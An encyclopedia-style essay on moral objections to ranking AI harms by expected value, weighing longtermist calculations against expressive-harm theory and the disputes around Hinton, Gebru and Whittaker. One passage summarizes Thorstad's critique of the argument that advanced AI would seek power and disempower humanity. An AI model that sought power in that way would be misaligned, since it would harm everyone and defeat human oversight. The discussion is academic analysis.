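# Expressive and Dignitary Objections to Ranking AI Victims by Expected Value

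## What expected-value triage is and what its critics object to

Expressive and dignitary objections are moral complaints against ranking the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) by expected value. Companies, governments and charitable funds have limited money and attention for these harms, and some of the people who run them set priorities by comparing expected values. An expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's size multiplied by its probability. Ranking by expected value can put present victims, meaning people whom AI has harmed or is harming now, below a small chance of saving very many lives later. Critics object that anyone who ranks people this way expresses disregard for present victims, or denies them a worth that nobody may price or trade.

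Matthew Raine, who blames the chatbot ChatGPT for the death of his son Adam in April 2025, testified before a United States Senate subcommittee that September. In his written statement, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), Raine quoted Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, on releasing AI systems and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low", then asked the senators and Altman, "low stakes for who?"

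Altman had made the remark that April in an interview with Chris Anderson, the head of the TED conferences. The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI* (2025) shows that Anderson had asked about departures from OpenAI's safety team, and Altman pointed to the company's safety record with something like a tenth of the world using its systems. Anderson objected that a track record is beside the point when the technology's power grows exponentially. Altman answered that a company has to care about safety throughout that growth, that the stakes rise as the technology becomes more powerful, and that people learn to build safe systems by releasing them and finding out what needs fixing. The argument has force, because a company that held everything back until its systems were very powerful would first meet many of their faults when mistakes do the most harm.

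Altman offered no calculation, but by saying "relatively low" he still ranked present harm below what could go wrong later. Earlier in the interview he had similarly classed bioterrorism, cyberattacks and loss of control over self-improving models as "big risks", and put disinformation and models saying things people dislike under "a lot of other stuff". None of this implies that a death is a small matter. Altman was presumably talking about the stakes for society as a whole, which can be low even when one family suffers the worst possible loss, while Raine was asking about the people who bear the losses.

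### Expected value and triage

Triage comes from emergency medicine, where staff who cannot treat everyone at once decide whom to treat first. Expected-value triage is the practice of giving limited money, attention or legal protection first to whatever does most good in expectation. To find the expected value of an option, one lists its possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each (v) by its probability (p), and adds up the products:

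EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Under expected-value triage, a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people counts as much as saving 5 people for certain. The expected value of 5 is an average over many imagined repetitions, not a forecast, because the gamble saves either 50 people or nobody.

Suppose a fund can spend $100 million either on preventing 200 deaths from chatbot failures or on reducing the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people now alive. If the money lowers the probability of the catastrophe by one in ten million, the second option saves 800 lives in expectation (8 billion divided by 10 million). That is four times as many as the first option, so expected-value triage ranks it higher. If the catastrophe would also prevent a trillion future people from existing, and the fund counts them, the expected total rises by 100,000 to 100,800.

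Suppose the fund's analysts were too optimistic, and the money would cut the risk by only one in a hundred million. The figure for living people then falls to 80, and the ranking reverses unless the fund also counts people not yet born.

| Use of the invented $100 million | Expected lives saved, living people only | Expected lives saved, with a trillion future people |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent deaths from chatbot failures | 200 | 200 |
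| Cut the catastrophe risk by 1 in 10 million | 800 | 100,800 |
| Cut the catastrophe risk by 1 in 100 million | 80 | 10,080 |

If only living people count, the fund should switch to the chatbot deaths once the cut in extinction risk falls below one in 40 million. If the trillion unborn people count too, it should switch only below about one in five billion. Nobody can estimate a grant's effect on extinction risk with anything like that precision, so the decision to count the unborn may well determine where the money goes before there is any evidence about the grant.

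All the lives in the catastrophe rows are probabilistic future lives, meaning the money would save them only with some probability. In the middle row, 800 of them belong to people alive today and 100,000 to people not yet born. In 9,999,999 cases out of ten million, the spending makes no difference to anyone's survival. The chatbot option protects users whom chatbots would otherwise go on to harm. Only some of those users are present victims, and the option does nothing for people who have already died.

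### A real calculation

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future. Their argument appeared as a chapter in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). The 2021 working paper behind it, *The case for strong longtermism*, includes a calculation for AI that follows the same steps as the invented fund's.

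Greaves and MacAskill start from a chance of at least 0.1% that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction over the coming century. They then estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk, which is a reduction of at least 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Spread evenly over the billion dollars, that is at least one in a trillion for every $100.

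What such a cut is worth depends on how many people the future holds. Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the expected number:

| Estimate | Expected future beings | Value of $100 spent on AI risk, in lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 10²⁴ | 1 trillion |
| Low | 10¹⁸ | 1 million |
| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | 100 |

The restricted estimate assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and that no digital minds ever exist. Even on this estimate, the AI spending does 4,000 times as much good as insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

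Almost all of that advantage comes from people who do not exist yet. Replacing the 10¹⁴ people with the 8 billion now alive reduces the estimate to 0.008 lives saved per $100, about a third of the figure for bednets. Expected-value triage has no built-in preference for the future over the present. Applied only to living people, it would move the invented fund's $100 million from both AI projects to bednets, which would save 25,000 people at $4,000 a life. The same reasoning can therefore favor a present victim of malaria over a present victim of AI.

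Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. The 0.1% risk figure is a deliberately cautious reading of surveys in which the median expert put the risk at 5%. The 1% reduction per billion dollars is their own estimate, not based on any survey or trial. They also say the field's neglect is crucial to their argument, and are unsure whether the argument would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on such work.

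An argument for heavy spending on AI risk can rest entirely on the interests of people alive today. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from what people will pay for their own safety. He values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's income per head. In most of the scenarios he modelled, this justifies spending at least 1% of national income on AI risk every year, without giving any weight to future generations.

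That conclusion is about whether spending is worthwhile, but triage also requires ranking the options. Jones's figures imply a value of about $10 million for each expected death avoided. At that rate, preventing 200 chatbot deaths is worth $2 billion, and even the weakest version of the catastrophe option is worth $800 million. Both are worth far more than the $100 million each would cost. The fund has to rank them only because it cannot pay for both, and a critic might fairly ask who decided that it should have $100 million rather than $200 million.

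### Three complaints

Raine's question can be read as several objections at once, each needing a different answer. Raine may have meant that Altman had undercounted the harm, that the wrong people were suffering so that society could learn, or that nobody who took the dead seriously would have chosen those words.

One complaint is that the sums are wrong. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes a leading argument for expecting an AI catastrophe, which holds that power helps with almost any goal, so advanced AI systems with a wide variety of goals will seek it, to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad replies that the usefulness of a thing does not show that an agent will pursue it by any means. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank. In a small test, Thorstad also asked GPT-4o to imagine being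 a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that language models understand such instructions better than older thought experiments led people to expect, but weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do when acting on its own, since the model gives up nothing by refusing in conversation.

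Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish their conclusion, which leaves the probability of catastrophe open. In the invented example, dividing the analysts' figure by ten is enough to reverse the ranking if only living people count. With the trillion included, a sceptic would have to divide it by more than 500. The 200 could also be too low, if it leaves out deaths that nobody has traced to a chatbot. Everyone in this dispute accepts the method and disagrees about the inputs, so better numbers would settle it.

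Another kind of critic accepts the expected-value estimates but objects that the distribution is unfair or violates rights. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, describes a sinking boat with two people aboard, Tom and Elena, only one of whom a rescuer can save. Both have a right to rescue. If they are moral equals, their rights are equally strong, and the rescuer should choose by something like a coin flip. To put Tom first would "amount to affirming that Tom's life counts more than Elena's". The argument rests on rights rather than on the message the choice sends, since a rescuer who favours Tom fails to treat equals as equals even if nobody is watching. Floris also argues that people in the distant future already have rights against us, though weaker ones than living people have, and that this is incompatible with strong longtermism.

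Fairness can also depend on how much each person stands to gain. Some philosophers deny that many weak claims can add up to outweigh a strong one. This seems to favor saving people from a dangerous chatbot over the catastrophe option, which improves each living person's chance of survival by only one in ten million. But if the 200 chatbot deaths fall unpredictably among the 500 million weekly users Altman mentioned in the TED interview, preventing them lowers each user's risk by only one in 2.5 million, so their claims are weak too. The objection is stronger when somebody already knows who is in danger.

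It also applies more strongly to a company than to a fund. A fund that chooses the catastrophe option leaves some people unhelped, whereas a company that releases a product to learn from its failures exposes people to a risk it created, and other people may benefit from the lesson. Most theories of rights treat imposing a danger as harder to justify than failing to remove one, so part of what is troubling in the Altman case would remain even if no one had ranked anything.

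The remaining complaint is that the ranking insults or degrades the people at the bottom of it, and only this complaint is expressive or dignitary. To isolate it, suppose that the calculations are correct and that nobody has a right to the money. Imagine two boards that each give the whole $100 million to the catastrophe option. One explains that its staff know about catastrophic risk and nothing about chatbots. The other explains that deaths from chatbots are a rounding error. The same people live and die in both cases, yet many would say that the second board has done the bereaved a further wrong. If they are right, neither a more accurate calculation nor a fairer division of the money would have prevented that wrong.

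### Expressive and dignitary forms

The complaint about insult covers two objections that people often treat as one. According to the expressive objection, a ranking is wrong because of the attitude it expresses towards people. This objection draws on a theory of expressive harm, which says that treating people on a principle that expresses a bad attitude towards them wrongs them, whether or not it also does them further damage. According to the dignitary objection, a ranking is wrong because it denies people a worth that nobody can price or trade, an idea that goes back to Immanuel Kant.

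Either objection can hold without the other. Suppose another foundation has already paid in full to prevent the 200 chatbot deaths, so the board can give its $100 million to the catastrophe option without trading anyone's life for anyone else's. In announcing the grant, the chair calls the people chatbots have already killed "edge cases." The board hasn't put a price on anyone, and nobody goes without protection as a result of its decision. The victims' families could still object to the contempt in the chair's words, and their objection would be purely expressive.

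Suppose instead that there is no other foundation. The board meets the families and tells them, sincerely, that each person who died mattered as much as anyone alive, and that it wishes it could pay for both projects. Everyone believes it. The board's attitude is hard to fault, and so is the message the public can fairly take from the decision. Yet the board still decided by comparing 800 expected lives with 200 and choosing the larger number. Someone who thinks a person's worth cannot enter into such a comparison will object as strongly as before.

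A fund can sometimes meet the expressive objection without changing where its money goes, by giving different reasons, using different words, or hearing from the people affected before it decides. To meet the dignitary objection, it would have to change how it allocates the money, perhaps by drawing lots or by keeping separate budgets that it doesn't weigh against each other.

The two objections also carry different burdens of proof. An expressive objector has to show what the ranking can fairly be taken to mean, which is disputable. Altman's "relatively low" can be read as a callous remark about the dead or as an ordinary engineering judgement about when to find faults. A dignitary objector doesn't need to settle that, but has to account for the dignity of the 8 billion people whom the catastrophe would kill. A rule against trading the 200 for the 800 does not, by itself, imply that the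 money should go to the 200.

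## When a policy expresses disregard for people

The invented fund's two boards gave all their money to the same project, but only the board that called chatbot deaths a rounding error seems to have insulted anybody. To turn that impression into an objection, a critic has to explain how a decision can express an attitude, and why that should matter when the decision leaves nobody worse off. The most developed explanation comes from American constitutional law. Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes argue in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000) that individuals, groups and governments have a duty to act in ways that express the right attitudes towards people.

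### Acting on a reason

Anderson and Pildes understand an attitude towards a person as a set of dispositions to notice things about that person, to have certain feelings, and to deliberate and act accordingly. Loving parents notice when their toddler pokes a key into an electrical outlet, feel alarm, and treat the danger as an urgent reason to step in. People express an attitude through action when they act on the reasons it gives them. A father who says he loves his daughter but never treats her interests as a reason to help her does not love her.

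On this view, moral rules require an agent to accept or reject certain goals as reasons for certain acts. They do not forbid whole types of act, such as lying, or require whatever has the best results.

A woman with a contagious illness does nothing wrong if she stays away from her mother in hospital to avoid passing it on. If she stays away to spare herself an unpleasant afternoon, she is callous. Her fault is treating her own comfort as a good enough reason not to visit her mother. The type of act can't be the fault, because she does the same thing in both cases. Nor can the goal, because nobody minds if she avoids television to spare herself unpleasantness.

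Anderson and Pildes add in a footnote that the callous daughter may still have a duty to stay away, because she may be contagious as well. An expressive objection can therefore be right about someone's reasons without showing that the decision was wrong. If a board funds the right project for a contemptible reason, that is a reason to replace the board, but not to move the money to another project.

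### Expressing, causing and communicating

An act can express an attitude that did not cause it. Musicians can play sad music without being sad. A law that takes away Black citizens' right to vote can express contempt for them even if the legislators who passed it felt none and acted to please white constituents. Those legislators are still culpable, because they treat winning an election as reason enough to disenfranchise people. An attitude can also cause behavior that does not express it. Excitement makes some people with narcolepsy fall asleep, but their sleep does not express excitement.

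Communicating an attitude requires more than expressing it, because the speaker must also intend the audience to recognize the attitude by recognizing that intention. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal a purse but don't communicate it, since she hopes nobody will notice them.

Anderson and Pildes also distinguish expressing an attitude from professing it, which means claiming to have it. They imagine a well-meaning government that puts up signs at public restrooms saying that Jews are welcome, and suggest that the signs might express more unease about Jews than welcome. They also imagine a judge who calls a crime horrific but then releases the convict without punishment, leading the public to conclude that the judge did not mean it. Some attitudes can be expressed only through actions, so a funder can achieve only so much by wording its press releases more kindly.

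### Who settles what an act means

People often misjudge what their own acts express. Teenagers who blare a car horn late at night may intend only to call a friend, but they express a lack of consideration by ignoring the neighbors' interest in quiet. A foreign visitor may not know that failing to shake hands is disrespectful. A book reviewer may make a novelist look simpleminded without being aware of any contempt. Anderson and Pildes therefore hold people accountable for the public meaning of their acts. That meaning is what others can fairly take an act to express in its social context, whatever the person intended.

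In another of Anderson and Pildes's examples, a white guest arriving at a hotel mistakes a Black man by the entrance for a valet and hands over his keys, without noticing the man's suit and briefcase. The guest has insulted the man, however sincerely he protests that he meant no offense.

The people affected by a policy do not settle what it expresses either. In *City of Memphis v. Greene* (1981), Black residents challenged a barrier that closed an all-white enclave to through traffic, much of it by Black drivers. Residents and expert witnesses testified to insult and humiliation, but the Supreme Court found no discriminatory purpose or constitutional violation. Anderson and Pildes do not say whether the Court got the facts right, and endorse only the principle that the experience of the people affected is evidence of what an act means but does not decide it.

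Common opinion can also be wrong. Until fairly recently, most Americans thought a man could routinely compliment his female colleagues on their looks without being disrespectful. The habit insulted many working women before people generally recognized it as an insult. Feminists could show that it was insulting by pointing out that men at work did not treat one another that way, and that the compliments fitted a long history of keeping women out of responsible jobs.

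People interpret an act's public meaning by looking at how it fits or clashes with the community's other practices, norms and history. The community need not have recognized that meaning already, but its members must be able to recognize it if they examine themselves closely enough. This is a reasonable description of how people argue about insults, but it gives them no procedure for settling the argument, since both sides can usually find some practice or piece of history that supports them.

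### A limit on how people pursue their goals

Expressive harm is the wrong of being treated on a principle that expresses a bad attitude. Anderson and Pildes illustrate it with neighbors who casually toss beer bottles onto your lawn. The mess is a burden, and their disregard for your interests is an expressive harm. If a storm had knocked over their trash can and blown the bottles there, you would have the mess without the expressive harm. If they had dumped the bottles conspicuously, as a declaration of enmity, they would also have communicated their attitude and invited you to become their enemy.

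In *City of Richmond v. United States* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose would make a city's annexation of land unlawful, whatever its effects. In 1970, Richmond was 52% Black. It then annexed land, which cut the Black share of the population to 42%, and replaced citywide council elections with wards, which gave Black voters representation in proportion to their numbers. The Court found no discriminatory effect in the new arrangement but sent the case back to the lower court to determine whether the city had meant to discriminate. The ruling rests partly on the wording of the Voting Rights Act, which forbids discriminatory purposes as well as effects, but the Court also said that an official act with such a purpose has no legitimacy under the Constitution.

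Anderson and Pildes compare their principle to the rules of grammar, which constrain how people speak but do not require them to produce more grammatical sentences. Likewise, the principle constrains how people act but does not require them to produce as much proper expression as possible. A benevolent person aims at other people's good rather than at being benevolent. Results still matter a great deal, because people show respect and concern largely by pursuing results that are good for others. Ignoring results is therefore one way of failing to show the concern that critics of triage owe to everyone a decision affects.

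Anderson and Pildes reject adding expressive harms to material ones because the two enter deliberation at different points. An expressive harm comes from acting on an unjustified principle, while a material harm is something the act causes. An agent needs acceptable principles first, and then uses them to look after people's material interests. If a fund estimated how much its ranking offends the bereaved, gave the offense a weight, and subtracted it from the lives saved, it would be treating its choice of principle as one of that choice's effects.

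That is a good argument against a particular kind of bookkeeping, but it does not show that avoiding an insult must always come first. Suppose that avoiding an insult to one person would lead to a thousand deaths. Anderson and Pildes could reply that a principle requiring this would itself show disregard for the thousand, so it was never the right principle. That is a fair reply, but it makes the choice of principle depend on how much is at stake. They acknowledge that their theory has no method for making that choice. It describes the form of moral constraints, and the content has to come from other values, such as equal concern and respect. Someone who ranks by expected value will answer that they already show equal concern by giving every life the same weight.

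Strudler (2001) believes that weighing insults in this way is itself disrespectful. In an example from *The Power of Expressive Theories of Law*, a judge could strike down the Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation in the American South, but fears that society is not ready and that the ruling would cause unrest and set back racial justice in the long term. So the judge asks whether to impose a little wrongful stigma now to prevent others from imposing more of it later. Strudler argues that anyone who reasons like this has already failed to show equal concern for the people affected, whichever way the judge rules.

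Critics say something similar about triage, but there are two differences. The judge would be enforcing a degrading law against innocent people, whereas a fund that spends its money elsewhere need not degrade anyone. The judge is also worried about racial justice, and many of the people a backlash would hurt are those the laws already stigmatize. It seems too harsh to say the judge shows contempt for them merely by asking what would happen to them next.

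### Silence and token compensation

A relationship such as friendship or equal citizenship partly consists of a shared understanding of how the parties regard each other. Anderson and Pildes argue that because both sides have to acknowledge the relationship, either can end it by withdrawing acknowledgment or prevent it from forming by withholding it. When the context demands a response, silence can therefore repudiate a relationship that the other party was relying on. They think this is why people wronged by a government so often want it to acknowledge the wrong and share their outrage.

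Paying someone can also be a way to recognize an injury and reaffirm the terms on which the parties are supposed to deal with each other, even when the payment falls far short of the loss. Anderson and Pildes cite evidence from land reform that wealthy landowners accept redistribution more readily when they receive token compensation. They also mention the nominal damages that American courts award when an official has violated someone's constitutional rights but the victim cannot prove actual injury.

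The landowners are weak evidence for this, since most people would rather have some money than none, and Anderson and Pildes say only that recognition "seems" to be the reason. Nominal damages are better evidence because they are worth almost nothing as money, so people who go to court for them presumably want something else. Still, the public wouldn't take a token seriously from someone who could easily pay in full, just as it doesn't take seriously the judge who condemns a crime but frees the criminal.

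Silence also means little unless someone had reason to expect a response. People have reason to expect one from a government that seizes their land, or from a company whose chatbot contributed to a death, but not from a foundation that has never had any dealings with the victims. If the foundation's silence were an insult, every donor would be insulting everyone it had never contacted.

### Whether meaning matters in itself

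Anderson and Pildes were responding to the legal scholar Matthew Adler. Adler's *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), which shares its main title with their article, examines whether a law's meaning bears on its moral status and concludes that expressive theories are unpersuasive. Adler grants that what a government says can matter because of its effects. Even a utilitarian who cares only about satisfying preferences will agree that officials ought to say whatever satisfies the most preferences. But that utilitarian is not an expressivist, because they value the words only for their effects.

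The core of Adler's argument is a survey of moral views, which Koppelman (2001) summarizes in *On the Moral Foundations of Legal Expressivism*. Adler starts with simple utilitarianism, then adds other views on which results decide what is right, then duties that hold regardless of results, and then specifically political principles. According to Adler, nothing on this list makes a law's meaning count for or against it in its own right. Stigma can damage people's self-respect, social standing or access to good things, but whether it does depends on circumstances, including whether anyone is listening to the government.

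Anderson and Pildes answer that Adler has confused expression with communication. On Adler's definition, an act that is not meant to convey a message has no meaning for an expressive theory to assess. Yet a government that segregates its public facilities and underfunds the ones for Black people expresses contempt, whether or not it intends to communicate anything. They also object to the survey. They regard expressive norms as rules about how to take welfare, desert and other considerations into account, so they would not expect such norms to appear on a list of considerations, just as multiplication does not appear on a list of the types of number but still matters to mathematics.

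Anderson and Pildes argue that when a government does communicate, it does something together with its audience. Once both understand that segregation laws express contempt, they deal with each other on that understanding, and Black citizens become a stigmatized caste even if they don't believe the message or feel hurt by it. Anderson and Pildes read Adler as holding that only people's reactions matter, which they say would make the state "accountable for everyone's attitudes but its own."

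In the rejoinder *Linguistic Meaning, Nonlinguistic "Expression," and the Multiple Variants of Expressivism* (2000), Adler mostly agrees that the two sides had been discussing different things. Adler separates four kinds of expressive theory, which concern a law's linguistic meaning, its meaning in the sense that dark clouds mean rain, its cultural impact, and the attitudes it expresses. Adler had attacked only theories about linguistic meaning, and took no position on the theory of attitudes that Anderson and Pildes defend. Linguistic meaning and expression can occur separately, since a shoplifter's glances express an intention without having linguistic meaning, and "Pass the salt" has linguistic meaning but need not express any attitude.

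A critic of triage who objects that a ranking sends a hurtful message has to show that the message does damage or find a mistake in Adler's survey. Adler's argument does not address objections to the reasons behind the ranking, though that does not make those objections correct. Koppelman notes that two other legal scholars, Steven Smith and Deborah Hellman, found that Anderson and Pildes had explained their theory without showing why expression should matter in its own right.

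### King Rex

Koppelman imagines a racist and antisemitic king, Rex, who stamps "BLACK" or "JEW" in large red letters on the official papers of his Black and Jewish subjects, fines them for walking in the parks, and regularly proclaims their inferiority. A private fund reimburses all their fines and legal costs and pays them for any distress. None of Rex's subjects agrees with him, and they all think he is an idiot, so his laws harm neither the self-esteem of his Black and Jewish subjects nor their standing among the others. Koppelman asks whether the people Rex targets have anything to complain about.

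On Adler's view, insults that do no other harm appear not to wrong people. Koppelman thinks they do, because people want and deserve recognition. The philosophers Jean-Jacques Rousseau and G. W. F. Hegel saw the desire for recognition as central to human life, and Koppelman objects that Adler's survey leaves out their tradition. Both also thought that the state exists largely to satisfy this desire by giving everyone equal standing. An insult from the state is therefore worse than one from a stranger, because it denies people something the state exists to provide.

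One difficulty with the story is that Rex also fines the people he insults and tries to keep them out of the parks. Someone might object to that as a violation of their liberty, no matter what it expresses or who repays the money. The story would be a cleaner test if Rex only stamped the papers and issued the proclamations. His subjects would still seem to have a complaint, though a weaker one, and it would be hard to explain without mentioning insult.

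Koppelman also gives a real example. Tourists who had wandered into the Supreme Court justices' private elevator found Justice Thurgood Marshall alone there, took him for the elevator operator, and asked for the first floor. Marshall played along, held the door for them, and enjoyed telling the story for years. Koppelman argues that the tourists still wronged him, since otherwise they would have had no good reason to feel embarrassed or apologetic. People also apologize for innocent mistakes, such as stepping on someone's foot, but the tourists had more to regret because they had assumed that a Black man in that building must be there to serve them.

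Vermont's civil unions raised the same question in law. In 2000 the state offered same-sex couples all the tangible benefits of marriage without the title. Koppelman asks readers who see no grounds for complaint to imagine that Virginia had once made the same offer to interracial couples.

Smith asked Koppelman whether this is just another argument about consequences, since people have a psychological need for respect. Koppelman partly agrees. If recognition is good in itself, denying it is a bad result, but that result is complete as soon as the insult occurs, so preventing it would require looking for insults rather than their effects. Koppelman also admits describing Rousseau's and Hegel's views without defending them.

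If Koppelman is right, an insulting policy can wrong people without damaging them. The argument is strongest against governments, because a private fund does not exist to give people equal standing. It also doesn't settle whether the wrong depends on uptake, meaning that the target notices and understands what an act expresses, because Rex's subjects and Marshall all understood what was going on. Anderson and Pildes would still count a contemptuous remark in meeting minutes that nobody reads as an expressive harm, but neither of Koppelman's stories shows that it wrongs anyone.

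### Attitudes that a group has not noticed

Most policies come from groups, such as boards and legislatures, and it is not obvious that groups can have attitudes. Anderson and Pildes, following the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, argue that a group has an attitude if its members have jointly committed to expressing it as a body. For example, every member of a neighborhood association may dislike a certain resident. If they have agreed to keep personal dislikes out of the association's business, the association itself does not dislike him and may even invite him to its parties.

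Blackburn (2001), in *Group Minds and Expressive Harm*, finds a contradiction in Anderson and Pildes's account. On Gilbert's full definition, a group believes something only if its members have openly and knowingly expressed their willingness to accept it together. A group therefore cannot have an attitude without being aware of it. But Anderson and Pildes also say that a group can express an attitude it has not noticed, and that expression brings an existing attitude into the open. On Gilbert's definition, the group does not have the unnoticed attitude, so it cannot express it in this sense.

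Critics could say that a policy expresses any attitude that would make sense of it, whether or not anyone holds that attitude. Blackburn thinks this would let them find almost any attitude in a policy. Kant's shopkeeper gives a child the right change out of self-interest, though honesty would have led him to do the same. Blackburn's habit of drinking coffee at eleven o'clock fits the principle of either drinking coffee or hurling racial abuse at eleven, but it would be absurd to condemn the habit for that, because the principle has no influence on what Blackburn does.

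Votes make the problem worse. Blackburn takes an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which three editors will publish a paper only if it is original, important and scholarly.

| Editor | Original? | Important? | Scholarly? | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three editors vote to reject the paper, although a majority thinks it passes each test. If the paper is about the philosopher Jacques Derrida, its author may complain that the journal considers work on Derrida unimportant, when two of the three editors think it is important. Bereaved families could make the same mistake if they infer a board's view of them only from its vote on a grant.

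Blackburn proposes a stricter test. A group is committed to a belief or goal only if there is no credible way for it to rationally stand by what it has openly affirmed without also accepting that belief or goal. It is not enough for the belief or goal to be the best available explanation. If one explanation is 20% likely and eight others are 10% likely each, the best one is still 80% likely to be false. But suppose a club bars everyone who lives south of a river, where residents are Black, while those to the north are white, and the river has nothing to do with the club's activities. Nobody could credibly say that the rule was about geography, even if no member ever mentioned race.

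Often there is no need to look for a hidden principle. The noisy teenagers simply fail to think about their neighbors, without following any rule of ignoring them. If they had respected their neighbors, they could not have behaved as they did. Blackburn points out that a charge of negligence depends only on what people did not think. Such a charge also makes the idea of expressive harm look unnecessary, because a rule against neglecting people's interests can rest on the ordinary harm that neglect tends to cause. A speed limit similarly exists to prevent accidents, and the police can enforce it without proving that a particular driver endangered anyone.

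Strudler replies that a rule justified by its good results would have to permit segregation if segregation had better results. This objection counts against justifying the rule by its results, but not against Blackburn's account of negligence, since Blackburn allows that the rule might rest on natural rights or Kantian grounds instead.

Strudler imagines a naive legislature that creates separate schools for two races, sincerely believing that this honors their different cultures. Given the country's history, reasonable people will see the law as racist. Strudler argues that the legislature has committed itself to a racist attitude without realizing it, much as someone who mishears "Amsterdam is ugly" as praise and says "I agree" has endorsed an insult.

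But someone who mishears a remark can agree with a criticism of Amsterdam without coming to dislike the city. Strudler concedes that such an act may reveal only that the person was lazy or negligent. This makes Anderson and Pildes's position consistent, but it also weakens the accusation. The law has a racist public meaning, and the legislature is guilty of not knowing, or not caring to find out, what segregated schools mean in its own country. Showing that the legislators held anyone in contempt would take further evidence about their reasons.

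### What a critic has to show

The claim that a policy expresses disregard for people thus has two readings. The strict reading concerns the agent's reasons, and the wide reading concerns the policy's public meaning. Neither depends on whether the targets notice or on what happens to them afterwards. The table applies these distinctions to some of the cases, but changes the hospital example so that the daughter hides her real reason and everyone believes she is ill.

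| Case | Disregard in the agent's reasons | Disregard in the public meaning | Uptake by the target | Further damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A storm blows bottles onto a lawn | No | No | No | Yes |
| A daughter avoids the hospital for her own comfort and hides it | Yes | No | No | Possibly |
| A naive legislature segregates schools | Carelessness at most | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| King Rex | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

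On the strict reading, a critic must first show that the offending reason governed the decision. If a group made the decision, the critic must find the reason in the group's stated criteria or recorded deliberations, or show that no innocent explanation of its conduct is credible. The critic must then show that someone with the right attitude towards the people affected would not accept that reason as justifying the act. Alternatively, the critic can show neglect, meaning that the group had a duty to consider certain people's interests and could not have decided as it did if it had considered them.

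On the wide reading, a critic has to show that the policy, or a silence where the context called for a response, looks like disregard given the community's history and other practices. Members of the community must be able to see this on reflection, even if most do not see it yet. It would also be wise to adopt Blackburn's test and require that innocent interpretations not be equally credible. Anderson and Pildes do not ask for this, but without it a determined critic could find disregard in almost any budget.

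Passing people over because the same money could save more lives elsewhere does not automatically meet the conditions for disregard on either the strict or the wide reading. This reason is more like the daughter's fear of infecting her mother than her wish for a pleasant afternoon. A critic who relies on the strict reading has to explain why someone who cared properly about the people passed over would refuse to act on that reason. On the wide reading, much depends on whether the decision-makers acknowledge the people who lose by the ranking.

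## What AI priorities say about present victims

A critic who wants to apply these conditions to AI can state the expressive objection in three premises:

1. A public ranking of AI harms places the harms of present victims below others.
2. In its context, the ranking manifests the attitude that present victims matter less than other people.
3. Acting on that attitude wrongs them.

If all three are true, whoever made the ranking has wronged present victims, even if it saves more lives than any alternative.

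The first premise can be true of a ranking of things other than people. A fire department that sends six engines to a burning chemical plant and one to a burning house has ranked the fires. The family in the house has no complaint as long as one engine can put out their fire.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and "matter less" has both a harmless sense and an insulting one. A heart surgeon has less reason than an orthopedist to treat a broken leg, but does not think people with broken legs matter less.

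The second and third premises are also easy to conflate. "Manifests" may refer only to a ranking's public meaning, while "acting on" refers to the agent's reasons. A critic who condemns the agent for acting on contempt must therefore show that contempt was among the agent's reasons, not just that the ranking looks contemptuous.

### Hinton, Gebru and Whittaker

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped make current AI possible, left Google so that he could speak more freely about AI's dangers. In a CNN interview (2023), Jake Tapper reminded him that Google had forced out another researcher, Timnit Gebru, and asked whether he wished he had stood behind the whistleblowers more. Hinton replied that they had "rather different concerns from mine" and that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. He added that their concerns "aren't as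 existentially serious" as the idea of AI systems becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

Gebru had co-led Google's Ethical AI group. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) recounts that Gebru and six colleagues wrote a paper warning that language models pick up prejudices from the text they learn from. Google told its employees to take their names off the paper. After a dispute over this in late 2020, Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google maintained that she had resigned. Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had earlier found that software that classifies faces had error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against 0.8% for white men. In 2023 police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, and held her for 11 hours after facial recognition software falsely matched her.

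Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, also left Google after a conflict. She says the company pushed her out for organizing staff against a military contract, while Google says she chose to leave. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Hinton's remark "stunning" and said she heard it as "Those aren't existential to me." In her paraphrase, Hinton is a rich investor in AI companies. Present harms do not affect his own life, and he fears a machine that would take power from men like him.

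The first premise holds here, since Hinton ranked one set of concerns above another. Whether the second holds depends partly on what "existential" means. People who work on catastrophic risk use it for threats to humanity's survival, and nearly everyone accepts Hinton's remark in that sense, because biased software will not cause human extinction. Whittaker used it for threats to a person's life or livelihood. In that sense a wrongful arrest can be existential, and Hinton's remark sounds as if he had not thought about people who are wrongfully arrested.

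Whittaker is guessing at Hinton's motives. Hinton had said in the same interview that a takeover would affect everyone, and the number of people at stake is a credible reason for his ranking that involves no contempt. Blackburn's test rules out an accusation while an innocent explanation remains credible, so it rules out the charge that Hinton acted on a belief that present victims matter less.

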